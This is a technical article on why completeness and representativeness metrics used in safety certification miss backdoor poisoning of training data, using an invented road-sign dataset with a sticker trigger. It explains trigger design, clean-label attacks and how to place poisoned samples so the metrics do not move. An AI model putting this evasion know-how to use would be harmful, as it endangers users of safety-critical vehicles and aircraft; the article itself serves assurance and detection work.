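# Why coverage and representativeness metrics miss rare backdoor triggers in training data

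## Training data, operating conditions and backdoors

Developers of safety-critical machine learning systems use coverage and representativeness metrics to find gaps in their datasets. A coverage metric, which standards usually call completeness, gives the share of the required operating conditions that occur in the data. A representativeness metric compares how often each condition occurs in the data with how often the system will meet it in operation. For example, if the training images for a car's camera system include no rain at night, the system is likely to do badly in those conditions. If rain at night is a required condition, developers can see from a coverage score below 100% that something is missing before the car is on the road.

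An attacker creates a backdoor by adding or altering a few training samples so that a rare pattern in the input, the trigger, makes the trained model produce an output the attacker chose. On other inputs, the model behaves as its developers intended. Developers and certifiers treat good coverage and representativeness scores as evidence that a dataset is fit for a safety-critical system, but adding a working backdoor can leave those scores unchanged or nearly unchanged.

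### The dataset and the operational design domain

The typical system here is a learned perception component, which is software that identifies what is in sensor data such as a camera image. To build a road-sign classifier, for example, engineers collect images, label each one, and run a training algorithm that adjusts a neural network until its outputs match the labels, instead of writing rules for recognising a stop sign. They keep a validation dataset for tuning and a separate test dataset for the final measurement. The network can learn any regularity that links images to labels in the training data, whether or not the engineers intended it.

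The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which the designers intend the system to work. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) takes its definition from a standard for automated driving and gives environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions as examples. In EASA's concept paper on machine learning, an ODD specifies a range and a distribution for each operating parameter, and the range of one parameter may depend on the value of another. Engineers may also add sensor parameters, such as brightness, contrast, or camera blur from vibration.

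To compare a dataset with the ODD, developers record attributes of each sample, such as weather, road type and time of day. A cell is one combination of attribute values, such as rain, urban road and night. The number of cells is the product of the number of values for each attribute, so it grows quickly as attributes are added. With two values per attribute, five attributes give 32 cells, ten give 1,024 and twenty give more than a million.

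*Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) uses a grid of 32 cells based on weather, road, time of day, traffic and speed. According to the paper, the safety standards leave the boundaries between values to more specialised standards or, where none exist, to expert judgement. Two teams with the same images can therefore define different cells and get different scores.

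Completeness checks can use only the attributes that somebody chose to record. This is a serious limit for images. EASA acknowledges that it is "impossible to codify all possible sets of backgrounds on images" and that checks of only simple parameters such as altitude or brightness "might be too shallow". The agency suggests additional techniques that work on the images themselves, but in practice a completeness figure for an operational design domain (ODD) describes only the recorded attributes.

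### Completeness and representativeness

EASA calls a dataset complete if it sufficiently covers the entire operational design domain (ODD) for the intended application, where the developer's data quality requirements define "sufficiently". Engineers usually measure this as the share of required ODD cells that contain at least one sample, or at least a set number. EASA calls a dataset representative if its key characteristics are distributed similarly to those of the inputs the application will actually receive.

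For cars, the corresponding document is ISO/PAS 8800:2024, *Road vehicles*. It covers AI in the safety-related electronics of series-production road vehicles other than mopeds, and has a clause on datasets, from their safety analysis to their maintenance. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues quote its definition of representativeness: the distribution of the data corresponds to the information in the environment of whatever the data are meant to capture, and the data are "free of biases". The specification lists completeness separately among its nine data properties. UL Solutions, a testing and certification company, gives the example of an incomplete training set that lacks one class of animal, so the model may miss such an animal on the road or mistake it for something else.

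Developers report both completeness and representativeness because a dataset can have either without the other. If rainy nights on urban roads make up one part in 500 of real driving, a dataset with equal numbers of images in all 32 cells is complete, but it contains far too many images of that condition to be representative. A random sample of 200 real images may match the overall proportions fairly well and still contain no images of that condition.

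### What the rules ask for

EASA sets numbered objectives for the applicant, the company seeking approval. Under DM-01, the applicant collects data in accordance with the ODD. Under DM-07, it verifies the data throughout their preparation. For this step, EASA suggests dividing the input space into hyper-cubes (multidimensional cells) and counting the data points in each. For representativeness, it mentions standard statistical tests such as the chi-square test. DM-08 comes near the end of development, and its means of compliance include checking that the test dataset covers the whole ODD "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness". A related objective for the trained model, LM-16, includes evaluating performance across all pairs of ODD parameters.

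The backdoors discussed here enter through the training data, so the relevant checks are mainly those under DM-07, which apply to training, validation and test data. The coverage wording in DM-08 concerns the test data.

How complete coverage must be is still an open question. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) reads the guidelines strictly. Its procedure, developed at the German Aerospace Center, accepts a result only when every relevant combination of conditions has been covered, and a single data point is enough to cover a combination. The paper also notes that nobody has specified how an applicant should demonstrate the "necessary level". EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), a research report from Airbus Protect, LNE and Numalis, tested a range of methods on aviation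 data. It concluded that no single method was enough and that all of them needed rigorous expert analysis.

EASA's concept paper is not binding. The agency describes the second issue, of March 2024, as a first set of usable objectives and not yet definitive guidance. On 10 November 2025, EASA moved towards formal rules by publishing Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 (Czech CAA, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). In the notice, EASA proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Aviación al Día reported plans for a second proposal in 2026 that would add the general framework to the rules for each branch of aviation (*EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation*, 2025).

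Article 10 of the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), in the text adopted in 2024, requires that training, validation and test data for high-risk systems be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the intended purpose. Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, lists data poisoning, the manipulation of a training dataset, among the attacks against which providers must take measures where appropriate. The Act therefore covers dataset completeness under data governance and poisoning under security.

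Neither article applies directly to cars or aircraft, which have their own product legislation. The Act requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules under that legislation. For systems that the Act covers directly, the duties now start later, on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

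EASA also separates data quality from security. Its definition of poisoning covers an attacker who alters data or a model to steer the learning algorithm's behaviour, with inserting a backdoor as one possible purpose. But it places the duty to look for poisoning under objective IS-01, on information security, and under the requirements for organisations. For checking a finished model, the agency suggests STRIP, in which testers blend other images into an input and watch whether the model's answer stays suspiciously constant. It adds that no protective measure has yet proved effective in all cases.

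The concept paper's example of poisoning is large-scale mislabelling, in which an attacker labels many helicopter images as aircraft. A count of labels might well reveal this, but a backdoor with a rare trigger needs far fewer changes.

Integrity, which is also on the ISO list, is the data property closest to the problem. EASA defines it as the assurance that the data have not been lost or altered since their collection. A checksum can support that claim for stored files, but it cannot detect that an attacker altered a sample before the developer collected it.

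### How a backdoor behaves

A backdoor consists of a trigger, the input pattern that activates it, and a target behaviour, the output the attacker wants whenever the trigger is present. In a road-sign classifier, the trigger might be a sticker and the target behaviour the answer "speed limit". *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) divides the life of a driving dataset into collection, annotation, curation and maintenance. An attacker with access to any one of these stages may be able to add a few poisoned samples, and both images and labels often come from outside suppliers.

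The poison count is the number of poisoned training samples, and the poison fraction is that count divided by the size of the dataset. A poison count of 250 is a fraction of 2.5% in a dataset of 10,000 and 0.0025% in a dataset of ten million. The distinction matters because, in experiments on language models, a near-constant number of poisoned documents was enough to install a backdoor across training sets of very different sizes.

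Testers measure a backdoor by clean accuracy and attack success rate. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that the model classifies correctly, and a successful backdoor barely changes it. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the target behaviour. If testers put the trigger on 1,000 stop signs and the model answers "speed limit" for 950 of them, the attack success rate is 95%. Only someone who knows or has guessed the trigger can measure this rate, so a developer with an ordinary test set sees only the clean accuracy.

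*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) demonstrated a backdoor in a classifier of US road signs, which mistook stop signs with a special sticker for speed limit signs. One of the triggers was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note. On signs without a trigger, the classifier was about as accurate as an unpoisoned one.

Poisoned samples can have correct or incorrect labels. In the simpler attack the label is wrong. For example, an image of a stop sign with a sticker is labelled "speed limit". Anyone who compared the image with its label would notice the mistake. EASA asks for special attention to label verification, but whether a check finds the poison depends on how many images are checked. If 250 images in a million are poisoned and a reviewer draws 1,000 at random, the chance of drawing at least one poisoned image is about 22%. A poisoned image that the reviewer does find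 looks like any other annotation error, and at an ordinary error rate of 1% the dataset would contain about 10,000 mislabelled images.

In a clean-label attack, the attacker puts the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class. For example, the attacker might put a sticker on speed-limit signs that are correctly labelled "speed limit". Reviewing the labels cannot reveal the attack, but the network may still learn to treat the sticker as evidence for that label. These attacks are generally harder to make work, because the network can already predict the label from the sign and the sticker adds little. They are also harder for any metric to detect, because the only clue is that a harmless object appears with one label more often than it should.

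### An invented dataset

The same invented dataset of road-sign images, with invented numbers, can illustrate how each metric is calculated. Each image has one of ten labels, including "stop" and "speed limit", and five recorded scene attributes: weather (clear or rain), road type (urban or rural), time of day (day or night), traffic (light or heavy) and vehicle speed (low or high). An attacker has added images of stop signs with a small yellow sticker on them and given these images the label "speed limit".

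| Quantity | Value in the invented dataset |
|---|---|
| Images, poisoned ones included | 1,000,000 |
| Cells (2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2) | 32, equally common, about 31,250 images each |
| Labels | 10, equally common, about 100,000 images each |
| Trigger | small yellow sticker |
| Target behaviour | the answer "speed limit" for a stop sign |
| Poison count | 250 |
| Poison fraction | 0.025%, or one image in 4,000 |
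| Clean images that also carry such a sticker | 10 |

Real datasets are never spread this evenly across cells. In the grid that Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use, road type influences both weather and speed, and time of day influences traffic, so some cells are much more common than others. Assuming equal cells simplifies the arithmetic, but it also makes the dataset look better than a real one, because no cell is empty and, if operating conditions are spread just as evenly, the proportions are right too.

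None of the five attributes records whether an image contains a sticker. If a developer sorted the million images by weather, road, time, traffic and speed, the poisoned ones would be spread among ordinary images of the same scenes.

Clean accuracy would not reveal the attack either. Only about one clean image in 100,000 carries a yellow sticker, so a test set of 100,000 clean images drawn the same way would contain one on average. If the model got that image wrong, accuracy would fall by 0.001 percentage points.

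The dataset includes ten clean images with a yellow sticker because people do put stickers on road signs, and a camera car will photograph some of them. A yellow sticker alone therefore doesn't prove poisoning. Of the 260 images that have one, 250 are poisoned, and these differ from the other ten only in that somebody planted them and gave them a false label.

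## How completeness is scored, and why poison does not lower the score

In scoring completeness, deciding which cells to require is harder than counting the cells that contain data. Engineers make most of those decisions from the ODD, before they look at individual samples.

### From attributes to a percentage

The procedure that Stefani and colleagues developed for aviation starts from the parameters of the ODD. Engineers first merge parameters that describe nearly the same condition, such as the type and the intensity of precipitation. They then work out how the remaining parameters depend on each other, and remove combinations that cannot occur or do not matter for safety. Next, they divide each parameter into bins, which are ranges of values, and make the bins narrower where small differences matter more. A cell is one combination of bins. Finally, they sort the data into the cells and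 calculate:

coverage = required cells with at least one data point ÷ all required cells

If the result is below the required 100%, the procedure lists the empty cells, and engineers run new scenarios to fill them.

Stefani and colleagues tried this on VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system under development that gives pilots vertical guidance when another aircraft comes close. Five variables describe each encounter. Two of them, the other aircraft's vertical rate and the previous advisory, do not affect the geometry in the scenarios studied, so the team gave each a single bin covering all its values.

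| Variable | Bins at first | Bins in the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical rate | 32 | 32 |
| Other aircraft's vertical rate | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advisory | 9 | 1 |
| Cells | 55,296,000 | 192,000 |

The team then removed cells in which no collision could develop. The aircraft can climb or descend at up to 3,200 feet per minute, or about 53 feet per second, so it can close a gap of about 533 feet in ten seconds. The team counts anything within 100 feet as a near collision, so it excluded encounters in which the aircraft were more than about 633 feet apart with ten seconds left. It also excluded encounters in which they were already moving apart. These two rules cut the 192,000 cells by 60.2%, to 76,416.

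The dataset's 1.97 million rows, taken from earlier simulations, filled 6,455 of the 192,000 cells (3.36%) and 2,001 of the 76,416 required cells (2.62%). Stefani and colleagues expected low figures because nobody had designed the simulations for coverage. They value the result for its list of missing cells.

Each filled cell held about 305 rows on average, but a single row in each, 6,455 in total, would have given the same 3.36%. More than two thirds of the filled cells (4,454) were outside the required set, and the data in them did not affect the final score. That is harmless in this study because those rows mostly describe aircraft that could not collide. In another dataset, a sample in a cell that experts had ruled out could mean that the rule or the sample is wrong, but the procedure would not report it because it lists only empty cells.

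Some metrics require more than one sample per cell. *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish, 2018) defines the coverage of a combination of attribute values as the number of items that match it, and calls the combination covered when that number reaches a threshold. The paper mentions a rule of thumb of about 30. In the invented road-sign dataset, each of the 32 cells has about 31,250 images, so every cell still counts as covered.

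Asudeh and colleagues also give security as a reason to measure coverage, because an attacker can look for inputs that a trained model gets wrong in regions with little training data. Filling those gaps is a sensible defense against that attacker, but it does not help against one who supplies the data used to fill them.

### Counting combinations of a few attributes

When a dataset has many attributes, covering every combination of their values is impractical. Software testers had the same problem with program settings, and a common solution is to require only combinations of a few settings at a time. A t-way combination assigns a value to each of t attributes, so rain (weather) and night (time of day) form a 2-way combination. The t-way coverage of a dataset is the share of valid t-way combinations that occur in it at least once.

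*Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement* (Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker, 2021), a draft paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives an example of a system with four settings, each of which is 0 or 1. Each of the six pairs of settings has four possible combinations of values, for a total of 24. The test set includes 19 of these, so its 2-way coverage is 79%. A combination that appears in several tests counts once.

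The case for this method comes from software, where one or two parameters cause most failures and progressively fewer involve three or more. Coverage usually falls as t rises. Kuhn and colleagues cite an analysis of manually written tests at Bombardier Transportation that found average coverage of 78.6% for 2-way combinations, 57% for 3-way and 13% for 6-way.

The road-sign dataset has ten pairs of attributes with four possible combinations each, which makes 40 two-way combinations. Every image contains ten of them, and six suitably chosen images include all 40. Those six already reach the maximum score, so adding more images cannot raise it. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) reviews eight metrics of this kind. Some, such as tuple density, also account for larger combinations, which helps testers compare test sets that already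 include every t-way combination.

Metrics also differ in whether they count the label as an attribute. Asudeh and colleagues exclude it by definition. K-projection coverage, a t-way measure for driving scenes, also excludes it. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) applies that measure to stop signs and railway tracks. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) includes the label.

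Including the label in a completeness score does not help it detect the road-sign attack. Ten labels and 32 scenes give 320 cells with about 3,125 images each. The poisoned images are labeled "speed limit", so each "speed limit" cell contains about eight of them and thousands of genuine speed-limit signs. All 320 cells are full with or without the poisoned images, so the score stays the same.

### Scenario coverage

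Developers of automated driving systems often describe their data as scenarios, such as another car cutting in, rather than as single images. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) distinguishes two types of coverage. Type I measures whether the collected scenarios cover all relevant aspects of the operational design domain (ODD), and Type II measures whether they cover everything relevant in the driving data.

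The Type I metric uses tags, which are labels for details such as "actor at left". For each pair of a tag and a scenario category, developers count the matching scenarios, up to a chosen number n. They add up these capped counts and divide by the highest possible total, which is n times the number of pairs. If n is 10, a pair with four scenarios adds four, and a pair with 5,000 adds ten.

Type II metrics start from the recorded data. The time-based version is the share of recorded moments that belong to at least one known scenario. De Gelder and colleagues tested both types on HighD, a set of vehicle trajectories that drones filmed over German motorways. They extracted more than 200,000 scenarios in ten categories and used 18 tags. Every pair of tag and category had at least ten scenarios, so Type I coverage was 100% for n = 10. But only about 75% of the recorded moments belonged to any of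 the ten categories. Adding a category for cars with no vehicle ahead would have raised this to 100%.

Type II coverage can fall when data are added, because each new moment enlarges the total and may match no known scenario. This makes it better suited to finding poison, but a poisoned image of a stop sign on a wet urban road at night does match a known scenario, so it does not lower the score. Even if all 250 poisoned images matched nothing, they would lower a score of 100% only to 99.975%. A drop that small would be noticeable only if everything else in the data matched a known scenario, which was far from true for HighD.

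*What Did I Learn?*, a 2025 paper on route planners for automated vehicles, proposes a coverage measure that resembles Type I and would count how many kinds of road context occur in the training data.

### Cells in a learned feature space

A neural network can describe an image more fully than recorded attributes do. A variational autoencoder, for example, compresses each image into a short list of numbers, called latent variables, from which it can approximately rebuild the image. Developers can then divide each latent variable's range into bins and count cells as before.

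*Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* (2020) defines such a score. It divides each latent variable into k sections of equal probability and requires at least one sample in every combination of sections. With ten variables and three sections each, there are 59,049 cells. DataEval's *Completeness*, a tool for checking datasets, is based on this work and cuts each dimension at its quantiles. It returns the centre of every empty box, which the user may be able to decode into a picture of what is missing. In the tool's own example, the missing picture is a partly hidden ship. (Its documentation says that a higher share of empty boxes means more complete data, which must be a slip.)

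A learned description could in principle include a sticker, since the network works on the pixels. But *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* points out that nobody chooses what the latent variables represent. The network learns to use them for whatever most improves its reconstruction of the images. Capturing a small sticker on 260 images out of a million would improve the reconstruction very little, so the sticker is unlikely to get a variable of its own.

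Input Distribution Coverage, a related metric described in *TEASMA* (2023), counts t-way combinations of latent features and ignores any input that does not resemble the autoencoder's training data. Poisoned images do not lower the score because the metric ignores those that look strange, and those that look ordinary probably have combinations it has already counted.

Some geometric metrics do not use cells. One measures the convex hull, the smallest region without dents that encloses all the samples. Another draws a sphere around each sample and adds up the volumes. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, note that a new sample inside the hull does not change the hull, and that the sphere method can give a coverage above 100%. An additional sample can increase either measure but cannot reduce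 it. All these metrics describe the inputs, unlike neuron coverage, which describes activity inside the trained classifier.

### Why added samples cannot lower the score

Once developers have fixed the required cells, adding samples to the dataset cannot lower the completeness score, whatever the samples show and whatever labels they carry. Existing samples stay in their cells, so the number of filled cells stays the same or rises, while the number of required cells does not change. The same reasoning applies to t-way coverage, Type I scenario coverage and any minimum number of samples per cell.

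An attacker may also alter existing images instead of adding new ones, for example by putting a sticker on a sign. If the alteration does not change the recorded attributes, such as weather and traffic, every image stays in its cell and the score is exactly the same.

Engineers normally regard this property as an advantage. Sahu and Carlan recommend adding noisy and deliberately difficult images to a test set, and say this does not affect domain coverage because the dataset only grows. That is right for a test set, but it also means that an attacker can add poisoned images to a training set without lowering its coverage.

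Adding data can turn a failed completeness check into a pass, but it cannot turn a pass into a fail. This also affects the order of the checks. In their August 2026 paper, Stefani and colleagues put the representativeness analysis before the completeness analysis. They argue that fixing the proportions means adding data, which would invalidate an earlier completeness check. That is true only if the earlier check failed.

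Adding images can lower the score when the cells depend on the data. DataEval's quantiles shift as the dataset grows, although adding 250 images to a million can shift a boundary by at most 250 places in the ranking. Scaling can have a larger effect. Cody and colleagues scale two dimensions of a learned feature space to run from 0 to 1 and cut the resulting square into 25 equal regions. A single extreme image could stretch the scale, squeeze the other images together and leave some regions empty. The coverage score could then fall because of one unusual image, not because of a backdoor.

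Once a cell has reached its minimum number of samples, adding more does not change the score. The 250 poisoned road-sign images raise the average cell from about 31,242 images to 31,250, but it had already reached its minimum. Representativeness scores compare the counts with each other by measuring distances between distributions.

Completeness also measures only whether the data cover the ODD, not whether they contain anything else. If every sign in the road-sign dataset had a yellow sticker on it, the dataset would still score 32 out of 32.

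### Comparing two datasets in either direction

A metric for comparing datasets removes this last limitation. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) introduced it to predict how well a model trained on one dataset would work on another. It is called set-difference combinatorial coverage. For two datasets A and B:

difference of B from A = t-way combinations in B but not in A ÷ all t-way combinations in B

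The result is the share of B's combinations that A lacks. It is 0 if A contains all of them and 1 if A contains none, and swapping A and B usually changes it. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Lanus, Lee and Freeman, 2024) describes a computer vision model trained on images from Southern California that did worse on images from Northern California, while a model trained on the northern images had no such drop in the south. The southern images lacked 12% of the northern combinations, while the northern images lacked only 2% of the southern ones.

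In a completeness check, B is the operational data and A is the training data, so the metric lists combinations that occur in operation but are missing from the training data. Reversing the comparison lists combinations that occur in the training data but not in the reference data. If the reference data are a smaller set of images that the developers collected and checked themselves, this shows which combinations in the outside suppliers' data are missing from that set.

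Researchers already calculate coverage in this reverse direction to anticipate classification errors. Cody and colleagues trained a classifier on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. As the rotation increased from 15 to 90 degrees, accuracy fell from 95% to 17%. Over the same range, the share of training combinations missing from the rotated images rose steadily from 4% to 28%, while the share of rotated combinations missing from the training data stayed between 5% and 10%. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error* (Cody and Freeman, 2023), a later study of six small datasets, used the reverse direction because it had tracked errors better.

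The digit experiment also shows how much depends on the choice of attributes. Cody and colleagues used four: the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, how dark the image is, and its region in a learned feature space. Only the last changes much when an image is rotated, so when they left it out, coverage no longer correlated with error, even though rotation was a large and obvious change to the images.

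A set difference can also be traced to individual images. At 15 degrees, 161 of the 10,000 rotated images contained at least one combination that was missing from the training data. The classifier labeled 81% of those images correctly, compared with 96% of the rest. A reviewer looking for poison could likewise start with the images that contain unexpected combinations. The 2024 slides by Lanus, Lee and Freeman list data poisoning under future research, including whether an attacker could use metadata coverage to direct an attack.

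### The road-sign dataset before and after poisoning

With the five recorded attributes, the road-sign dataset covers all 32 cells both before and after the attacker adds the 250 images. Its 2-way coverage also stays at 40 of 40. The reverse set difference from a clean reference is empty because every poisoned image shows an ordinary scene.

Suppose the developers record a sixth attribute, whether the sign has a yellow sticker on it. This doubles the number of cells to 64. Before poisoning, images without stickers fill 32 cells. The ten clean images with stickers fill at most ten more, so the score is at most 42 of 64, or 66%. The attacker then adds 250 stickered images spread over all 32 scenes, about eight per scene. All 64 cells now contain at least one image, so the score rises to 100%.

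| Score | Before poisoning | After poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Five attributes, one image per cell | 32 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
| Six attributes, one image per cell | at most 42 of 64 | 64 of 64 |
| Six attributes, five images per cell | at most 34 of 64 | 64 of 64 |
| Six attributes, 30 images per cell | 32 of 64 | 32 of 64 |
| Six attributes, 2-way combinations | 60 of 60 | 60 of 60 |

The 2-way score is already 100% before poisoning if the ten clean images with stickers include both values of every other attribute. Two of these images would be enough if they differed in every other attribute.

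The rise in the score from 66% to 100% is worse than no change. Before poisoning, the list of empty cells includes at least 22 scenes with a stickered sign, and a developer who follows the procedure would photograph them. The new images would be labeled correctly and would teach the network that a stop sign with a sticker is still a stop sign. After poisoning, the list is empty, so the developer has no reason to collect these images. If each cell must have at least 30 images, the cells are still listed as incomplete, and filling them takes about 700 more stickered images. These might weaken the backdoor, although the developer would be collecting them to fill cells, not to counter an attack.

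The reverse set difference does respond to the poison once the developers record stickers. Suppose a trusted reference of 100,000 clean images contains no stickers. The poisoned training data fill 64 cells and the reference fills 32 of them, so the other 32 give a reverse difference of 50%. Those 32 cells contain 260 images, which one person could look through in an afternoon, and 250 of them are stop signs labelled "speed limit". In the direction that measures completeness, the difference is still 0%.

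The reverse list ignores how many images each cell contains, so a cell with one image of a harmless sticker looks the same as a cell with eight poisoned images. The list would still contain up to ten cells if the attacker had added nothing. In a real dataset with twenty attributes and more than a million possible cells, two clean collections from the same roads would differ in a great many cells, and the reviewer would have far more than 260 images to check. Combination frequency differencing adds counts by label, which are one way to shorten the list.

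## How representativeness is scored, and how far a small poisoned share moves it

Unlike a completeness score, a representativeness score depends on the exact share of images in every cell. Each new image slightly raises the share of its own cell and lowers the shares of all the others. Poisoned images can therefore move the score, by an amount that depends on their share of the dataset and which cells they fall into.

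### Where the expected proportions come from

Developers can count the images in each cell of a dataset, but the expected proportions are harder to obtain. ISO 34503, a standard for describing operational design domains (ODDs), defines a vehicle's target operational domain as the real-world conditions it may encounter. Because some of these conditions can fall outside the ODD, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues compare a dataset only with the part of the target domain inside the ODD.

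Sources for the expected proportions include traffic surveys, weather archives and specialists' judgement. A specialist might say that most driving happens on highways in the daytime, and engineers then turn this into a probability. Such an estimate could easily be wrong by a percentage point, 40 times the poison fraction in the road-sign dataset.

### Four ways to measure the difference

To see how the usual measures work with one attribute, suppose developers expect 80% of images to show clear weather and 20% to show rain, but their dataset of 1,000 images has 700 clear and 300 rainy ones. In the formulas below, dₖ is the share of the dataset in cell k, pₖ is the expected share, N is the number of images, and Σ is the sum over all cells.

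Total variation distance = ½ × Σ |dₖ − pₖ|

In the example, this is half the sum of 0.1 and 0.1, which is 0.1. Total variation distance is also the largest difference in probability between the two distributions for any cell or group of cells. At a distance of 0.05, no group of conditions is more than five percentage points too common or too rare.

Jensen-Shannon divergence = ½ × Σ dₖ ln(dₖ ÷ mₖ) + ½ × Σ pₖ ln(pₖ ÷ mₖ), where mₖ = (dₖ + pₖ) ÷ 2

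This measure comes from information theory and compares each distribution with the average of the two. It is 0 when they are identical and reaches ln 2, about 0.69, when they have no cell in common. The weather example gives only 0.0067, because the result depends on the square of the difference when differences are small.

Chi-square statistic = Σ (observed count − expected count)² ÷ expected count

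With 800 clear and 200 rainy images expected, the statistic is 100² ÷ 800 + 100² ÷ 200, or 62.5. Developers compare it with a threshold that a random sample from a population with the expected proportions would exceed only 5% of the time. For two cells, the threshold is about 3.8, so they would reject this dataset. Unlike the first two measures, the chi-square statistic grows with the size of the dataset. If 10,000 images had the same 70:30 split, the total variation distance would still be 0.1, but the chi-square statistic would be 625.

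Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a kernel instead of cells. A kernel is a function that scores how similar two images are, for example from 0 to 1.

MMD² = average similarity within the dataset + average similarity within the reference data − 2 × average similarity between the two

If both sets come from the same distribution, an image resembles images from the other set as much as images from its own, and the result is close to 0. The simplest kernel gives 1 for two images from the same cell and 0 for any other pair. With this kernel, MMD² equals Σ (dₖ − pₖ)², and the MMD in the weather example is about 0.14. With a smoother kernel, developers can compare images using numerical features that a neural network extracts, without sorting the images into cells.

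### Representativeness as an interval

The expected proportions are themselves estimates, and a single distance hides how uncertain they are. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, who work at the University of Warwick, calculate an interval instead. They start with a prior guess yₖ for the share of each cell and update it with counts cₖ from n observations of real operation:

expected share of cell k = (s × yₖ + cₖ) ÷ (s + n)

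The strength of the prior guess, s, is measured in observations. If s is 10, the guess counts as much as ten observed scenarios. Because nobody knows the right value of s, the Warwick group uses a range of values and reports the lowest and highest resulting distances.

Their numerical example uses their grid of 32 cells, with 60% of operational driving on highways and 65% by day. They then build a suite of 1,600 scenarios that deliberately overrepresents difficult conditions. For example, it gives bad weather 1.4 times its normal weight and urban roads 1.3 times theirs. With s between 5 and 20, the total variation distance lies between 0.00114 and 0.00452, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence between 0.00000 and 0.00004. They conclude that the suite is highly representative.

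These distances look too small for a suite with so much added bad weather. Comparing the operational and suite probabilities directly gives a total variation distance of about 0.11. The reported distances are also almost exactly proportional to the prior strength s, at 0.0011 for s = 5, 0.0023 for s = 10 and 0.0045 for s = 20. The formula produces this pattern if the operational counts are the suite's own 1,600 scenarios, and the paper does use the same symbol for both. In that case the interval mostly reflects the weight given to the prior. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues acknowledge that the two distributions often come from the same limited data and plan to address this in later work.

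If developers estimate the expected proportions partly from the dataset they are checking, the poisoned images change both the observed and the expected proportions, so their effect on the distance largely cancels out. With s = 10 and 1,600 scenarios, that effect would be about 160 times smaller than with an independent reference.

### An upper limit on the effect of poison

Even with a perfect, independent reference, a small poison fraction can move these measures only a little. Suppose a share e of the dataset is poisoned, and the poisoned images have shares qₖ in the cells while the clean images have shares cₖ. The share of the whole dataset in each cell is then:

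dₖ = (1 − e) × cₖ + e × qₖ

Poisoning changes cell k's share of the data by e × (qₖ − cₖ), and the same formula holds for any group of cells. Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so no group's share can rise or fall by more than e. The total variation distance to any reference therefore changes by at most e. In the road-sign dataset, this limit is 0.00025, whatever the 250 images show and however the developers define the cells.

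An attacker who alters existing images instead of adding new ones faces the same limit, because altering a share e of the images can move at most that share from one cell to another.

MMD has a limit of the same form, changing by at most e times the MMD between the poisoned and the clean images. If the kernel runs from 0 to 1, the MMD between those two sets cannot exceed the square root of 2, so the limit is about 1.4 × e, or 0.00035 in the example. Jensen-Shannon divergence can rise by at most e × ln 2, or about 0.00017.

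The chi-square statistic squares the differences. If the clean images match the expected proportions exactly, the poison raises it by:

N × e² × Σ (qₖ − pₖ)² ÷ pₖ

If all the poisoned images are in one cell with an expected share p, the sum is (1 ÷ p) − 1, which is 31 for one of 32 equally common cells.

These limits apply to the size of the change, which can go in either direction. If a dataset has too few rural night scenes, poisoned images of such scenes bring it closer to the expected proportions and improve its representativeness score.

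### All 250 images in one cell

Suppose all 250 poisoned images in the road-sign dataset show rainy nights on urban roads with light traffic and low speed, which is one of the 32 cells. The 999,750 clean images are spread evenly, so each cell has about 31,242 of them. The poisoned cell then contains about 31,492 images, 242 more than the expected 31,250, and each of the other cells has about eight too few. The total variation distance is 242 ÷ 1,000,000, or about 0.00024.

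A clean dataset would rarely be this even. If developers draw a million images at random from equally common conditions, the count in a cell typically differs from 31,250 by about 174. Across all 32 cells, these chance differences give an average total variation distance of about 0.0022, nine times the effect of the poison.

| Measure | Effect of 250 poisoned images in one cell | Average from random sampling alone |
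|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.00024 | 0.0022 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.00000024 | 0.0000039 |
| MMD with the same-cell kernel | 0.00025 | 0.00098 |
| Chi-square statistic | 1.9 | 31 |

Chance differences between samples partly hide the poison, so the two effects on the distance do not simply add up. Poisoning raises the average distance that developers would measure from about 0.00222 to 0.00228. The distance varies by about 0.0003 from one clean random sample to the next, which is five times the increase from poisoning.

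The chi-square test gives a similar result. With 32 cells, the 5% threshold is about 45. The statistic averages 31 for a clean random sample, and the poison raises that average to about 33. The test would reject the poisoned dataset about 8% of the time, compared with 5% for a clean one. The attacker would have to put about 670 images in this cell to raise the average to the threshold.

If the attacker spreads the 250 images over the cells in the expected proportions, every qₖ equals pₖ and all four effects are exactly zero.

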